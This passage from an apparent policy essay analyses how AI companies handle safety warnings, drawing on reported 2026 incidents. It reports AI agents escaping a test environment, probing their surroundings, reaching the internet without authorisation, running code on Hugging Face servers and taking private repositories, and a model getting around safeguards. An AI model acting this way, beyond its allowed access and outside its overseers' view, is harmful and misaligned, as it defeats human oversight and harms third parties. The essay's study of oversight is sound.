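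Even so, the employees were worried about the right kind of weakness. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models in the July tests ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. After the attack, OpenAI promised to spend much more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. When it reviewed old records, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during an earlier training run. But it had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring tools for this review, so ordinary monitoring in the spring might have missed some of this behaviour.

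The evidence that executives received a warning is fairly good, because reporters read the messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on unnamed employees. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for safety issues, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the article, he does not deny that the exchange took place. The New York Times disclosed a conflict of interest, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

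These emails may look more prophetic in hindsight than they were. Reporters look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and staff at a large AI company probably send many complaints about monitoring that are never followed by anything dramatic. To judge how badly the executives erred, we would need to know how many similar warnings they received and how many they acted on. But their reported answer was poor whatever happened next. They could have argued that the monitoring was adequate or that the models were too weak to do much harm, but they cited a release date, which supports neither claim.

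These employees had already noticed a problem, spoken up and reached people with power. An anonymous internal hotline would have added little, since OpenAI's compliance team mainly checks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information. The employees needed to report to someone who could overrule the executives and did not share the executives' deadline, such as an independent board committee or a regulator.

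Specific, technical warnings fared somewhat better. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to DT Next. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. People without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer. Once the right engineers saw the report, though, they could reproduce the problem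 instead of relying on Wardle's word.

Internal warnings can also stop a release. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. That warning seems to have passed all six steps, but it came at a time when ignoring it would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models because one had got around new safeguards. Problems that managers fix quietly rarely make the news, so public cases probably understate how often internal warnings work.

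### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Employees are less likely to speak up if they think they will lose their jobs for it, and a single disputed dismissal can create that impression. In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive whose case Sayidali and colleagues used to argue for a federal law. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that Beiermeister had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

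OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency. The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her objections had nothing to do with its decision.

The suspicious timing is weak evidence of retaliation because objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job. If an executive objects to one launch every twelve weeks, and her company dismisses her on a random day for an unrelated reason, there is a 50% chance that the dismissal will come within six weeks of her latest objection. The 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues propose would cover her almost permanently if each objection counted as a protected report.

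Better evidence would include the date of her colleague's complaint, the investigator's notes, and records of how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. It would also show whether the people who dismissed her had discussed her objections. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence, and publishing it could expose the colleague who complained. A court could examine it privately, but only if she had a legal claim to bring.

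She might not have had one, even if her objections were the real reason. Sexual content in a chatbot is very unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which had taken effect only days earlier. California's general whistleblower law would help only if she had suspected the launch would break a law, such as one that protects children.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. Some of those colleagues may decide not to object to the next launch, even if OpenAI dismissed her for the reason it gave. To reassure employees, a company could ask an independent reviewer to examine the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern.

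### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon made his warning public instead of using a confidential channel. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that senior people at AI companies believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade and expressed more fear in private than in public. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

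Coxon had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He left Anthropic after four months, and its staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest. Leaving meant that he gave up money and had no stake in the company's valuation.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that growing pressure to win would force companies to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models, Mint reported. A tip-line investigator would have had no broken rule to look into. Coxon wanted companies to coordinate, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, according to Khaleej Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

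*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's claim that senior researchers share his fears, but it doesn't show that the fears are justified, because both men could be making the same mistake.

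The next three weeks brought commitments from two AI companies and a lawsuit. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised to give outside evaluators access from inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay but did not match his commitment, Lau and colleagues report. Four subscribers to AI products then sued the companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown would violate antitrust law.

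The government responded mostly with voluntary measures. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord promising internal controls, oversight teams and external auditors.

It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. The day after he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI paused training on 25 September after a separate failure of its safeguards. California's governor signed two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors within days of the resignation, but legislators must have been working on them long before. Coxon probably helped draw public attention to the subject and may have affected when company leaders spoke, though Amodei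 had endorsed a slower pace before Coxon resigned.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, Amodei signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories, along with five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Amodei's name appeared slightly later, and the post suggests that he may have waited so that his staff would not feel pressure to sign.

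Nearly half of the signatories of the 2024 letter withheld their names. In 2026, many of the signatories were senior enough to set company policy themselves. Altman's name was not on the letter, but OpenAI's official account shared it, apparently endorsing it.

Employees can speak up much more easily when their bosses agree with them. The 2026 letter was also less threatening to companies because it asked for tools that would make slowing down possible and did not accuse any employer of a lapse. Its signatories did not need anonymity or a confidential channel.

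The September promises were consistent with the letter but fell well short of what it asked for. The White House accord was a voluntary agreement with American companies, not an international effort. A company can slow its own work, but it cannot verify that a competitor abroad is doing the same. The signatories had plenty of expertise and influence, but they still depended on governments for the most important step, organizing an international effort.

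### Dangers that nobody can report

Reporting channels work best when someone knows about a specific lapse and other people can check it. The team that saw forbidden internet access in late May had that kind of information. A report could have given the date, the model and the software involved, and an investigator could have checked those details against the logs.

By contrast, no reporting channel would have helped between 8 July, when the agents rebuilt their message board, and 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody at the company knew during that time that the agents were online again. In those eleven days, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI needed better automatic monitoring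 and a properly isolated network. DT Next reported that a later review of OpenAI's records found more cases of unauthorised internet access that everyone had missed.

Coxon's warning raises a different difficulty, because his colleagues already knew about the danger he described and disagreed about how likely it was. Whether a future model would try to escape human control is a scientific question. An official who received a hundred confidential reports from researchers would learn that many experts were worried, which is useful, but she could not tell from the number of reports whether they were right. Hotline staff would have to pass such concerns to people who can design experiments or set policy.

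Employees often raise broad concerns about AI together with reports of specific failures. A researcher may believe that superintelligence will be uncontrollable and also know that her company skipped a test last Tuesday. Hotline staff can ask her to separate the two, so that an investigator can check the skipped test without first settling whether superintelligence can be controlled.

### False alarms and leaks

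Critics of reporting channels worry that they will produce too many false alarms, and the screening example earlier showed that even a fairly accurate screener passes on more harmless calls than serious ones. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the recipient does with it. Suppose that pausing a test for a day costs $1 million, that an escape would cost $100 million, and that a pause always prevents it. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape exceeds 1%. If the chance is 5%, 19 out of 20 pauses will be unnecessary, but each pause will prevent $5 million in losses on average.

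On these figures, OpenAI's on-call staff could have been wrong to continue on 27 June even if they thought an escape very unlikely. The real losses are unknown, and the calculation leaves out fatigue. Staff who have stopped nineteen harmless tests may pay less attention to the twentieth alert. Companies can limit this by pausing briefly to check the facts and telling the person who raised the alarm the result.

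Leaks are a more serious objection when the report describes how to attack something. Other companies also use Artifactory, so if an OpenAI employee had published the agents' method in June, criminals might have copied it before the software's maker could fix the flaw. OpenAI notified the maker privately, which was the right way to handle the technical details. But an employee could have warned a regulator that agents were reaching the internet without describing their method. The risk of leaks is a good reason to choose recipients carefully and keep reports short, but not to forbid outside reports altogether.

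### Candour and company politics

Joshua Achiam feared that colleagues would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Legal scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack could also lead staff to write less down. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. An engineer who lets a suspicious test continue now has reason to expect that a lawyer will read her notes. If she records less as a result, the next failure will be harder to investigate.

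AI companies could extend aviation's protection for honest mistakes to staff who explain their decisions after an incident. Discouraging outside reports would not guarantee candour. OpenAI employees spoke to The New York Times after the company, by their account, had dismissed their concerns or acted on them too slowly. Executives who want fewer leaks could start by responding better to such concerns.

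Employees may also use safety reports to win arguments about strategy. Someone who wants to slow AI development or cancel a rival's project could describe every disagreement as a violation. Coxon avoided this by admitting that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, which made his account more credible. Executives can also dismiss a real lapse because the person reporting it is a known critic.

It is best to judge the evidence in a warning separately from the motive of the person who gives it. Hacktron's researchers wanted recognition and had used a competitor's model, but they had still found a way into OpenAI's systems. The same approach works for an employee with strong opinions about superintelligence, if she reports something an investigator can check.

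### Weak regulators and borrowed credibility

Many warnings would go to officials who lack the knowledge or power to use them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, thought the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but told The Indian Express that he could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. California requires some incident reports but decided that this attack did not meet its definition.

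Even experts struggled with the evidence. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that those models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. His team had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. A state official with thousands of pages of logs to read and no experience of AI agents would find the work much harder.

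This partly supports the case for inside warnings, since an employee can tell an official which week and which system to examine. But it also means legislators who create a tip line should pay for technical staff and give them the power to demand records. Otherwise, employees will take the risk of reporting to an office that can only pass their warnings on.

A channel can also help a company look accountable without changing anything. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the story about ignored emails by pointing to the company's internal reporting channels, but the complaint was that executives had received the warning and put the schedule first. Outside investigations can have the same effect if the company sets their limits. OpenAI chose which week METR's investigation would cover, though the 91-page report still revealed alarming details about the attack that OpenAI had not made public.

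Companies could answer this suspicion by publishing how many safety warnings they receive, how long they take to decide on them, and how often they change a plan in response. An outside auditor could check a sample against the original messages and interview the people who sent them. A high number of changed plans would not prove that the company was safe, and managers could inflate the number by counting trivial changes. The auditor should therefore focus on the warnings that managers rejected, starting with any rejected because of a release date.
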